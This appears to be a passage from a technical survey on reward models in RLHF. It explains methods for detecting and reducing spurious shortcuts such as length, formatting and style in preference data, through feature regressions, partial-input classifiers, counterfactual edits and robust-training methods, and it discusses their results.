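### Which features a reward model rewards

Another approach is to estimate how much reward each feature earns. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* for the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label whether each text had each of 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model might learn by accident.

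They then used linear regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same, with a separate baseline for each prompt. They call this number the feature imprint. They compared two versions of a small OpenAssistant reward model, only one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF.

| | Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint of harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
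| Imprint of eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with human choices in HH-RLHF | 57% | 74% |

The 17-point rise in accuracy could have come from any mixture of features. The regression imprints suggest that the model came to reward harmlessness and relied less on eloquence, though it still rewarded eloquence somewhat.

A pair-by-pair comparison also shows changes that the average hides. The model trained on HH-RLHF disagreed with people on 26% of the pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with people and the later one didn't. Not all of these disagreements are reward model errors. When both versions disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched that choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when both agreed with it. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the dataset. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo might also share a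 bias.

The regression is still subject to the identification problem. It can separate harmlessness from eloquence only because some texts have one without the other. If nearly all harmless answers contained an apology and apologies weren't among the 19 features, the estimate for harmlessness would include the apology's effect on the reward. The estimates also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's assessment of which texts are harmless.

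### Values across Olmo 3's training stages

A more direct way to measure a language model's values is to see which ones it favours in its own answers. Researchers did this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. The evaluation has 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. Another language model judges how strongly each answer favours or opposes the two values, and a Bradley–Terry model uses these judgments to rank all 265.

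The ranking changed most during supervised training on instructions and DPO. It changed less when the model learned to reason step by step, and least during the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Supervised training moved safety-related values up the ranking, probably because the data included examples written for that purpose. DPO moved them back down, and the final model gave safety fairly low priority.

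Preference accuracy would not have revealed this. If the chosen answers in a dataset comply with risky requests more often than the rejected ones, a model that becomes more compliant will rank more pairs correctly. A high score would then be a sign that the model had learned this unwanted compliance.

The researchers also tried to predict the changes from the training data. For each DPO pair, they subtracted the model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They averaged these differences and measured how closely the average pointed toward each value. The predictions were generally better than chance, and using 1% of the data gave similar results. But some failed, and the researchers call their overall findings somewhat inconclusive.

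The evaluation also has an identification problem. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answer that most strongly favours the value is usually a refusal, so a model that refuses more often will appear to care more about many values. The researchers found that the tendency to refuse was strongly related to the value rankings of many leading models. They then wrote questions designed not to prompt refusals, but the safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together. General caution may explain much of the ranking, in which case the evaluation measures far fewer than 265 separate values.

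## Tests that show the classifier only part of each pair

Deciding which of two answers is better should normally require the prompt and both answers. A developer can check whether this is true of a dataset by hiding part of each pair and training a classifier on the rest. If a classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers correctly predicts 95% of the labels, a reward model could also reach 95% accuracy by using length alone.

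The idea for these tests comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the label should depend on both sentences, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do badly, but often it doesn't. In SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers read each premise and wrote the hypotheses, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes their writing habits. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", where "not" is a clue to the label even without the premise. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a model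 trained on SNLI hypotheses alone reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for one that read both sentences and about 33% for guessing.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones. Language models seem to share some habits, so it is worth testing preference data for these habits even when many models wrote the answers.

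### Setting up the tests

For tests that use measurable features, the developer calculates each feature for both answers, subtracts one value from the other and fits a logistic regression to the differences. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a few features in place of a language model. The regression should have no constant term, because a constant alone would predict every label if the data always list the chosen answer first.

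All pairs that share a prompt should go on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, if several pairs ask for the capital of Australia, a classifier that counts words can learn that "Canberra" wins and "Sydney" loses, and its test score will reflect one memorised fact. The risk is small for a classifier that sees only length, since its single weight can't memorise much, but it grows as the classifier sees more of the text.

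The table lists five tests, from cheapest to most expensive.

| What the classifier sees | What to train | What a high score shows | A legitimate reason for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each answer | Nothing, or a regression with one feature | Length predicts the label | Longer answers contain more useful detail |
| Style features | Logistic regression | Form predicts the label | Careful writers also organise their answers well |
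| Word counts | Naive Bayes or logistic regression | Vocabulary predicts the label | Some words carry the substance, as in a refusal |
| Both answers without the prompt | A reward model | The label rarely depends on the question | Some errors are visible without the question |
| The prompt and the start of each answer | A reward model | The openings predict the label | Good answers often begin with the conclusion |

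A better baseline than 50% is how well a careful person would do seeing only the same part of each pair. 50% isn't always right, for the reasons in the last column. For example, anyone can see that "2 + 2 = 5" is wrong without knowing the prompt.

All five tests can reveal clues in the dataset, but a model trained on the complete pairs may not use them. To find out whether it does, the developer has to check the model's accuracy on pairs where the clue points to the wrong response.

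### Length, and the pairs where it fails

Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 950 of 1,000 held-out pairs. The other 50 are counter-shortcut pairs. The table shows how many pairs three imaginary models get right.

| | Longer answer chosen (950 pairs) | Shorter answer chosen (50 pairs) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Model A | 948 | 22 | 97% |
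| Model B | 922 | 48 | 97% |
| Model C | 950 | 50 | 100% |

Models A and B both get 970 of the 1,000 pairs right. Model B is about equally accurate in both groups, so length probably has little influence on it. Model A gets only 44% of the counter-shortcut pairs right (95% confidence interval roughly 31% to 58%), which is no better than guessing. The overall score doesn't show this difference, because a model with 30 errors could get anywhere from 20 to all 50 of the counter-shortcut pairs right.

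Model C's perfect score rules out length as the sole explanation, because a rule that used only length would have missed 50 pairs. It doesn't rule out other shortcuts or combinations of them. Suppose that only the chosen answer contains a list in 45 of those 50 pairs, and that the rejected answer is never the only one with a list in the other 950. A rule that picks the answer with a list, and otherwise the longer one, then gets 995 right. Only the other five pairs could distinguish this rule from good judgement, and adding one more feature to the rule might get those right too.

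Wrong labels make the results harder to interpret because they are concentrated in the small group. If 1% of all labels are wrong at random, the longer answer was actually better in about 10 of the 50 counter-shortcut pairs. A perfect judge of quality would then match only about 40 of the 50 labels, so Model C's 50 out of 50 would be suspicious. With only 50 pairs, a developer can read them all.

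The same table works for any of the other tests. The developer runs the partial classifier on the held-out pairs, collects those it gets wrong, and checks how the full model does on them. This finds counter-shortcut pairs even when nobody knows which combination of features the classifier learned.

### Style features

Style tests can confirm a suspicion about a dataset, as when Curci and colleagues separated two generators' answers by formatting alone, but they can also count in a dataset's favour. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the better answer depends on what a particular user cares about. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers, following a list of the user's criteria for the chosen one and avoiding them for the rejected one.

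They then trained two style-only classifiers on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. Each user contributes only one question, so no question appears in both sets. One classifier used the relative frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry almost no content. The other used five measurements of the answer: length, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. The last two columns show Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy as a judge, with and without the user's criteria.

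| Subject | Function words | Five measurements | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash with the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 65.0% | 62.4% | 72.4% | 97.8% |
| Lifestyle | 64.5% | 63.3% | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Society and culture | 61.4% | 64.9% | 75.5% | 98.6% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably reveal the label. That is fair if "reliably" means close to 100% accuracy, and the last column suggests that most of the missing information is in the users' criteria. But 65% accuracy is well above chance. Six conventional reward models averaged between 54% and 71% on the benchmark, so the style classifiers roughly matched or beat some of them.

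The 65% may also understate how well style separates chosen from rejected answers. The first classifier had 150 features but only about 600 to 860 training pairs, depending on the subject. It is also unclear from the description whether the classifiers judged answers one at a time or in pairs. If they judged single answers, 65% would correspond to roughly 71% on pairs, assuming that scores for chosen and rejected answers follow independent normal distributions with equal spread. In general, a low score is evidence only about what that particular classifier could find.

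There is better evidence that the reward models weren't relying on style. They had not trained on this benchmark, so they could not have learned its quirks. When Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, though this check deserves some caution because its starting scores differ from the main results by up to 6.5 points for some models. The reward models could also have used general quality instead of personal criteria. Human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for general quality on a five-point scale, and a reward model could use that difference without knowing anything about the user.

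### Word counts and automatic searches

A word-count classifier needs no list of suspicious features, because it gives every word and two-word phrase its own weight, and these weights are easy to read. If "unfortunately" and "furthermore" have some of the largest weights, the label probably depends on phrasing. If the top words are technical terms that belong in a correct answer, the classifier may have learned some of the subject. It can't detect patterns such as "more than three bullet points" unless certain words tend to appear with them.

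Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for such patterns. Their method has five steps before any attempt to repair the model:

1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples in batches of 40 and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second language model checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. The program then merges patterns that pick out nearly the same examples.
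3. A statistical test measures how strongly each pattern is associated with a label on 70% of the examples. The surviving patterns must pass again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times.
4. For a trained classifier, the program looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will make that particular mistake unusually often.
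5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of individual examples while keeping their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the method counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

On a natural language inference dataset, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after the third step. The language model BERT used nine of them and its successor RoBERTa used six, although both had trained on the same data. On film reviews, BERT used none of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test, even though the patterns' odds ratios averaged about 5. A model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on a strong association in the data.

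They also cite the pattern with the highest odds ratio in the inference data (10.0), which neither model passed the test for using. This example is weaker than it looks because the test had only 27 edited examples, too few to be reliable. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some patterns that did pass.

For RewardBench 2, they ran only the first three steps, so the results describe the benchmark, not any reward model. The odds ratio is the odds that an answer with the pattern has the stated label, divided by the same odds for answers without the pattern. The last column below is calculated from the published odds ratios and the share of answers with each pattern that had the stated label.

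| Section | Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Correct, with the pattern | Correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 100% | – |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Staying on topic | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 18% | 58% |
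| Factual accuracy | Headings | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% | 24% |

Ravuru and Srivastava describe the pattern in the first row as apologetic refusals, but it also requires a particular kind of prompt. Apologetic language alone has a lower figure, 25.5. No rejected answer in the sample had the first-row pattern, which would make a plain odds ratio infinite. The 161 therefore presumably includes a correction for the empty cell, and its exact size means little. Refusing to share personal information is also often the right response, so this is a poor example of a spurious pattern.

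The result for staying on topic is more troubling. An answer picked at random is correct 25% of the time, but one of 300 words or fewer is correct 58% of the time. This adds to the suspicion that the off-topic answers are easy to spot for reasons other than their topic.

In the section on precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed. That could mean the section is clean, or that its shortcuts are hard to express as a line of code. The search can't detect vague properties such as tone, and it can report patterns that aren't shortcuts. In the section with several correct answers per question, one pattern that passed was whether the name of a Harry Potter house was present. This looks like the Canberra problem, because splitting the data by label instead of by prompt can put answers to the same question on both sides of the split.

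### Both answers without the prompt

The strictest version of this test trains a new reward model on pairs with the prompts removed. Researchers more often take an already trained reward model and remove or swap the prompts, which shows whether that model uses them.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that scored well on common benchmarks, by replacing each prompt with random ones from the same dataset. The reward margins between the two answers stayed centred on their original values, which showed that the model had learned which answer to favour almost regardless of the prompt.

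Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, also rescored answers under the wrong prompt and found that an answer usually scored higher with its own prompt than with another. This is compatible with the previous result, because a wrong prompt can lower both scores in a pair without changing the margin between them. If two answers score 5 and 3 with the right prompt and 1 and −1 with the wrong one, each score drops by 4 but the margin is still 2. The prompt affects both scores but not which answer scores higher. A test for prompt use should therefore measure changes in the margin.

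Mao and colleagues split each margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two answers, and a prompt-related part. If m(x) is the margin under prompt x, the prompt-free part is the number m₀ that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(m(x) − m₀) = ½

The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce these two answers. Subtracting m₀ leaves the model with no average preference between the two answers, so any remaining preference must come from the prompt.

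In the Everest example, the margin was 1.4 in favour of "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low" over "100 °C". If the prompt were about boiling water at sea level, the preference should reverse. Suppose the two prompts have equal weight. If the margin changes to −1.4, the prompt-free part is 0 and the whole original margin came from the question. If it only falls to 1.0, the prompt-free part is 1.2 and the question contributed 0.2, possibly because the model scores the longer answer higher whatever the question is.

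To see what ordinary training does, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs. The prompt-free margin quickly grew for those pairs and became negative for the rest, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. They then changed the training to use pairs with small prompt-free margins first and the others later. This raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%.

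A second dataset included copies of pairs with an extra instruction, such as to answer as briefly as possible, that reversed the label. Every added label was right for its prompt, but a model that ignored the prompts would be trained on the same two answers with opposite labels. Ordinary training scored 52.0% without the added pairs and 46.4% with them. The new method scored 51.6% with them, so they barely lowered its score.

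On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 72% to 82%. Some of that gain could come from format, given the boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. A separate test avoided that problem by using reward models to select the training pairs for DPO. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.6% with the new method and 30.5% with ordinary training.

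A large prompt-free margin isn't always a fault, since clear writing and correct arithmetic are good whatever the question. The split also assumes that the two parts add together. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a score.

In mathematics, the result of removing the prompt can be hard to interpret. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time when the reward model was given the problem and 66.1% when it wasn't, compared with 64.4% without any selection. Attaching the wrong problem changed the scores more than removing the original did, and so did replacing the numbers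 in the problem, especially on school mathematics.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models respond more to whether a solution is coherent than to whether it answers the question. Much of the result could have a less worrying explanation. Worked solutions usually restate the problem's numbers and what must be found, so hiding the problem may hide very little. A wrong problem adds a contradiction, which the reward model evidently detects. To make the test informative, a developer would need solutions that don't repeat the problem, or pairs in which one answer correctly solves a slightly different problem.

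### The start of each answer

The last test keeps the prompt but only the first part of each answer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025, *Shallow Preference Signals*) trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets truncated this way, then tested the models on RewardBench.

| Training dataset | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
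| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Models trained on the first 40–50% of each answer did about as well as those trained on full answers, and on RLHFlow they did better. The pattern also appears in SHP, so it isn't limited to text from language models. DPO gave similar results. Training Llama 3.1 8B on full Skywork answers raised its length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%, while training on only the first half of each answer raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarter gave no gain.

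The total scores stayed stable, but scores in individual subjects changed a lot. With Skywork data, cutting the answers to 40% lowered the Chat score from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised the Reasoning score from 70.4% to 81.0%. With RLHFlow data, cutting them in half raised Reasoning from 59.8% to 83.7%. Removing the ends of answers probably didn't teach the model to judge reasoning better. Half of the Reasoning score comes from mathematics pairs whose final answers have different formats, and a model trained on the cut answers had less chance to learn a preference between such formats. This could explain the increase, though Qi and colleagues didn't test it.

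Qi and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Average test accuracy was 88% with full answers, 87% when they kept 40% of each answer, and 70.5% when they kept only the first tenth.

An opening can be informative for good reasons, since it often shows whether the writer understood the question, whether the answer is a refusal and what the conclusion will be. Cutting every answer by the same percentage still lets the classifier use length, because half of a 400-word answer is twice as long as half of a 200-word one. A developer can exclude length by keeping the same number of words from every answer, for example the first 50.

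The test is most useful when the developer knows where the answers start to differ in quality. If two solutions are equally good until one makes an arithmetic error in its last line, nobody can tell from the first half which is better. A classifier trained on first halves should score 50%, and a score well above that means the first halves contain a clue unrelated to the error.

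## Tests that alter the pair and watch the score

Finding a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it, as BERT's results on film reviews showed. Counter-shortcut pairs give better evidence, but a dataset may contain few of them, and those few may differ from the other pairs in subject or difficulty. Editing an answer and scoring it again avoids this problem. If the edit changes only the intended feature, that feature must be the cause of any change in the score.

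### Two kinds of edit

A surface edit, such as removing bold text, changes a shortcut without changing the quality of the answer. A quality edit does the reverse, for instance by putting a wrong number into a solution without altering its length or layout.

If a reward model has learned the intended criterion, a surface edit should not change the margin, and a quality edit that makes the chosen answer worse should shrink or reverse it. If the model relies on the shortcut, the surface edit should change the margin and the quality edit should have little effect. RM-Bench reports this second pattern for answers about Schrödinger's cat, where a factual error barely changed the score but extra length raised it.

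Together, the two edits can separate a model's weight on quality from its weight on a shortcut, which accuracy couldn't do in the earlier example. A surface edit changes the margin by the shortcut weight times the size of the edit, and a quality edit changes it by the quality weight times the size of the edit. A developer needs both, because a model that gives every answer the same score passes every surface-edit test.

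*DynaCF* measures the absolute change in the margin after a surface edit to the chosen answer, and also counts a flip if the edited answer scores below the rejected one. These measures can disagree. If bold text adds 1 to a score, removing it from the chosen answer lowers every margin by 1 but flips only the pairs whose margin was below 1. Long training on a trivially separable dataset may widen the margins to 5 or more, so there might be no flips. Doubling every score also doubles the change in margin without affecting any ranking. Dividing the change by the average margin on the unedited pairs solves this.

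### One pair, edited both ways

In the Everest pair, the chosen answer ("About 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low") scored 1.4 higher than the rejected one ("100 °C"). The chosen answer is correct, but it is also longer.

A surface edit could change the rejected answer to "On top of Mount Everest, water boils at 100 °C". This has as many words as the chosen answer but only adds a restatement of the question. A quality edit could leave the rejected answer alone and change the chosen one to "About 100 °C, because the air pressure is so low". Both answers then give the wrong temperature, and the difference in word count does not change.

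| Margin after the surface edit | Margin after the quality edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | The model judges the temperature |
| 0 | 1.4 | The model rewards length |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | The model does some of both |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | Something else separates the answers |

In the last case, the model might be rewarding the word "About" or the presence of a reason, since neither edit changed them. If both margins fell to 0, the contributions of temperature and length wouldn't add up to the original 1.4. The model might then respond only to temperature and length together, or one of the edits might have changed something unintended.

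Even the result in the top row could mislead. Low air pressure makes water boil below 100 °C, so the temperature in the edited answer is wrong and also contradicts the reason given. A model could score the answer lower for that contradiction alone, without having learned the boiling point on Everest. Changing the temperature to 40 °C instead would make the number wrong but keep it consistent with the reason.

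Any edit is likely to change a score slightly, so a single pair is not enough to draw a conclusion. If the change in margin varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 0.05.

### Ten reward models on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench. The transformations fall into three families:

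- Controlled transformations follow a template. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both answers. Another places the chosen answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it.
- Naturalistic transformations imitate everyday noise, such as typos and speech recognition errors, or paraphrase the text.
- Domain-targeted transformations apply to code, mathematics or safety. Examples include renaming a program's variables and surrounding a harmful request with jailbreak text.

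Few edits preserve quality perfectly. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks arguably makes it a little worse, and a reward model could reasonably lower its score. Wu and colleagues therefore look mainly at rankings, because the better answer should still score higher if both get the same quotation marks.

The ten models tested all scored well on RewardBench in late 2024. The table shows accuracy for three of them before and after some of the transformations. The Critic model picks the better answer instead of scoring each answer.

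| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Chosen answer placed before the prompt | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| "# bad" on each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
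| "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |

A fall toward 50% is hard to interpret, because it can mean that the edit made the text unreadable to the model. The look-alike letters probably had this effect, since they look the same to a person but a language model processes them as different characters. Accuracy well below 50% requires a consistent preference for the wrong answer. The misleading code comments pushed eight of the ten models below 50%, and one to 10%. When both programs carried the same comment, most models did about as well as before, so they evidently treated "# good" and "# bad" as judgments of the code.

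Appending the other program to the original was just as harmful, even though the added lines come after a return statement and never run. Seven models fell below 50%. These adversarial edits show that surface text can override a reward model's judgement of code, but not that the model learned to do this from a shortcut in its training data.

Swapping the mathematics formats tests for a known shortcut, since RewardBench's chosen solutions always box the final answer. A model that relied only on the box would fall from 95% to 5% after the swap. The ten models' changes ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 23, so the format influenced most of them but did not decide every comparison. The Skywork model's 73% score after the swap may still overstate its mathematical ability, because the swap left other differences between the two sets of solutions.

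The transformations also changed which model looked best. Among the seven models that score answers individually, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

### Training without naming the shortcut

If training with a method designed to remove a shortcut raises accuracy on pairs where the shortcut misleads, the original model was probably relying on it. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) formally prove that the identification problem described earlier arises when a shortcut is perfectly correlated with quality. Solving it requires new pairs or constraints that break the correlation.

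Wu and colleagues did this with paraphrases. They trained a reward model to predict ratings and added a penalty for scoring an answer differently from its paraphrase:

loss = [r(x, y) − s]² + α[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

Here s is the rating, y′ is the paraphrase and α is 10. Although the model saw only paraphrases in training, it also became more robust to the other transformations. On Chat Hard pairs, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the transformed pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. Extra data also explains part of the result, since adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples reduced the drop to 12.9 points.

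RRM pairs each prompt with answers to other prompts, without rewriting any answers. It labels an answer to the given prompt as better than an answer to another prompt, and labels two answers to other prompts as a tie. A bolded answer that wins under its own prompt can therefore lose or tie under another, which makes bold text a weaker clue. The method requires no list of shortcuts, but it can only weaken those that work regardless of the prompt.

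RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts RRM targets matter less in mathematics and code. Another possibility is that RRM weakened a preference for boxed answers, which would lower the Reasoning score even if the model judged mathematics as well as before.

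A planted shortcut gives clearer evidence. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. By the earlier formula, this prefix alone predicts the label with only 55% accuracy. They then added it to randomly selected new answers and had RRM and an ordinary reward model each pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the prefix less often. The prefix was unrelated to quality, so better judgement of content can't explain the ordinary model's preference for it.

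Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use edits that change an answer's quality as training data. In their method, CROME, a language model lists attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy. It then improves a rejected answer or worsens a chosen one on a single attribute, and the original and edited answers form a new pair.

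Editing an answer to change its quality often changes surface features too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. CROME therefore pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The length difference is the same under both questions, but the label changes, so the reward model can't fit both labels using length alone. Developers don't have to name length or any other shortcut, but the method relies on a language model to identify what makes an answer good.

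The table shows average accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly. For the second column of results, Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed reWordBench themselves and used a different model, Gemma 3 27B, to write CROME's edits.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 67.9% |

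Srivastava and colleagues also found that quality edits worked better with tied pairs than without them. The ties rest on the questionable assumption that an answer has no merit once the question changes. Bomb-building instructions and a polite refusal would tie under a question about gardening, although only the instructions are dangerous. The assumption caused no obvious harm, since accuracy on RewardBench's Safety section rose from 77.5% to 87.1%.

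### Training with a list of shortcuts

The method in Ye, Zheng and Zhang's *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), called PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of user ratings), needs the list of features in advance. It measures length and vocabulary variety by rule, and uses GPT-4o to rate features such as sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. During training, it penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each feature. Including helpfulness is questionable, because a good reward model should usually score helpful answers higher.

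PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On answers from RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet its RM-Bench accuracy was 90.6% when style favoured the correct answer and 46.9% when style favoured the wrong one. This 44-point gap is about as large as the Skywork model's 42-point gap in the earlier comparison.

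Style therefore influenced the comparisons despite the near-zero correlation. Formatting may explain some of the gap, because Ye and colleagues don't include it among the features they describe. A correlation across many prompts can also hide a preference within each one. If prompts that call for long answers tend to get low scores, the overall correlation with length can be zero even though the longer answer to a given prompt usually wins.

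*DynaCF* names four types of shortcut: length, formatting, verbosity and tone. It uses fixed rules to remove them from chosen answers, then gives each training pair a weight of

max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the pair's margin plus a penalty for flips. If the edits move the margin by 0.5 on average without causing a flip, the pair counts half as much as usual. The method recalculates these weights throughout training. Calculating them just once, before training, made the model worse than ordinary training did, probably because it had not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits were meant to reveal.

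*DynaCF* also tried the edited answers as extra training pairs. This lowered overall RM-Bench accuracy from 73.1% to 72.6% or less, so the edits were more useful for finding suspicious pairs than for training.

### Reweighting the data to change a benchmark result

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) use a benchmark, rather than a list of features, to specify the problem. They want a model that does worse on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where style helps, and better on the hard ones, where style misleads. Their method, patterning, calculates how much weight each training pair should have to produce this change.

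They first sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. For each training pair, they then calculate its susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The researchers compute the covariance across the altered copies. If a pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the hard loss, χ for the hard comparisons is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the hard loss. The researchers combine these estimates into a weight for every pair and train a new model. In their main experiment, about 5% of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, so they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

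The table compares patterning with *DynaCF* on RM-Bench. Accuracy on normal comparisons, where the answers have matching styles, helps show whether a model has become better at judging content.

| Method and model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DynaCF*, Qwen3-4B | 91.3% → 91.1% | 74.4% → 78.2% | 41.3% → 50.0% |
| *DynaCF*, Qwen3-8B | 90.3% → 90.4% | 76.6% → 78.0% | 49.8% → 54.4% |
| Patterning, one target per difficulty level, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
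| Patterning, separate targets for five subjects, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 82.0% | 70.6% → 71.2% | 42.4% → 52.6% |

Patterning with the simpler target made the model less dependent on style but no better at recognising correct answers. Its gain on hard comparisons came with an equally large loss on easy ones. In chat, easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% while hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, as one would expect from a model that ignores style. *DynaCF* raised normal and hard accuracy with almost no loss of easy accuracy, so it seems to have improved the model's judgement of content as well.

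The simpler target had the serious side effect of reducing easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on safety prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs much less weight, partly because the chosen answers were longer. Restoring their normal weight reduced the loss from 44 points to 13. Although length is a shortcut in much of the dataset, the longer answers in these pairs were also more helpful.

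The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so the gains on it are partly built in. On RewardBench 2, which they also consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the simpler target and 4.3 with the finer one. Reusing the simpler target's weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights evidently depend on the model family as well as the data. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

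### When the edit is at fault

Language models often change more than they are instructed to. A model told to add a list may also correct the grammar or adopt a more confident tone. *RATE* (2024) points out that checking an edit by eye usually confirms the intended change but can miss unintended ones. It therefore has the model rewrite the answer a second time to undo the change, then compares the two rewrites.

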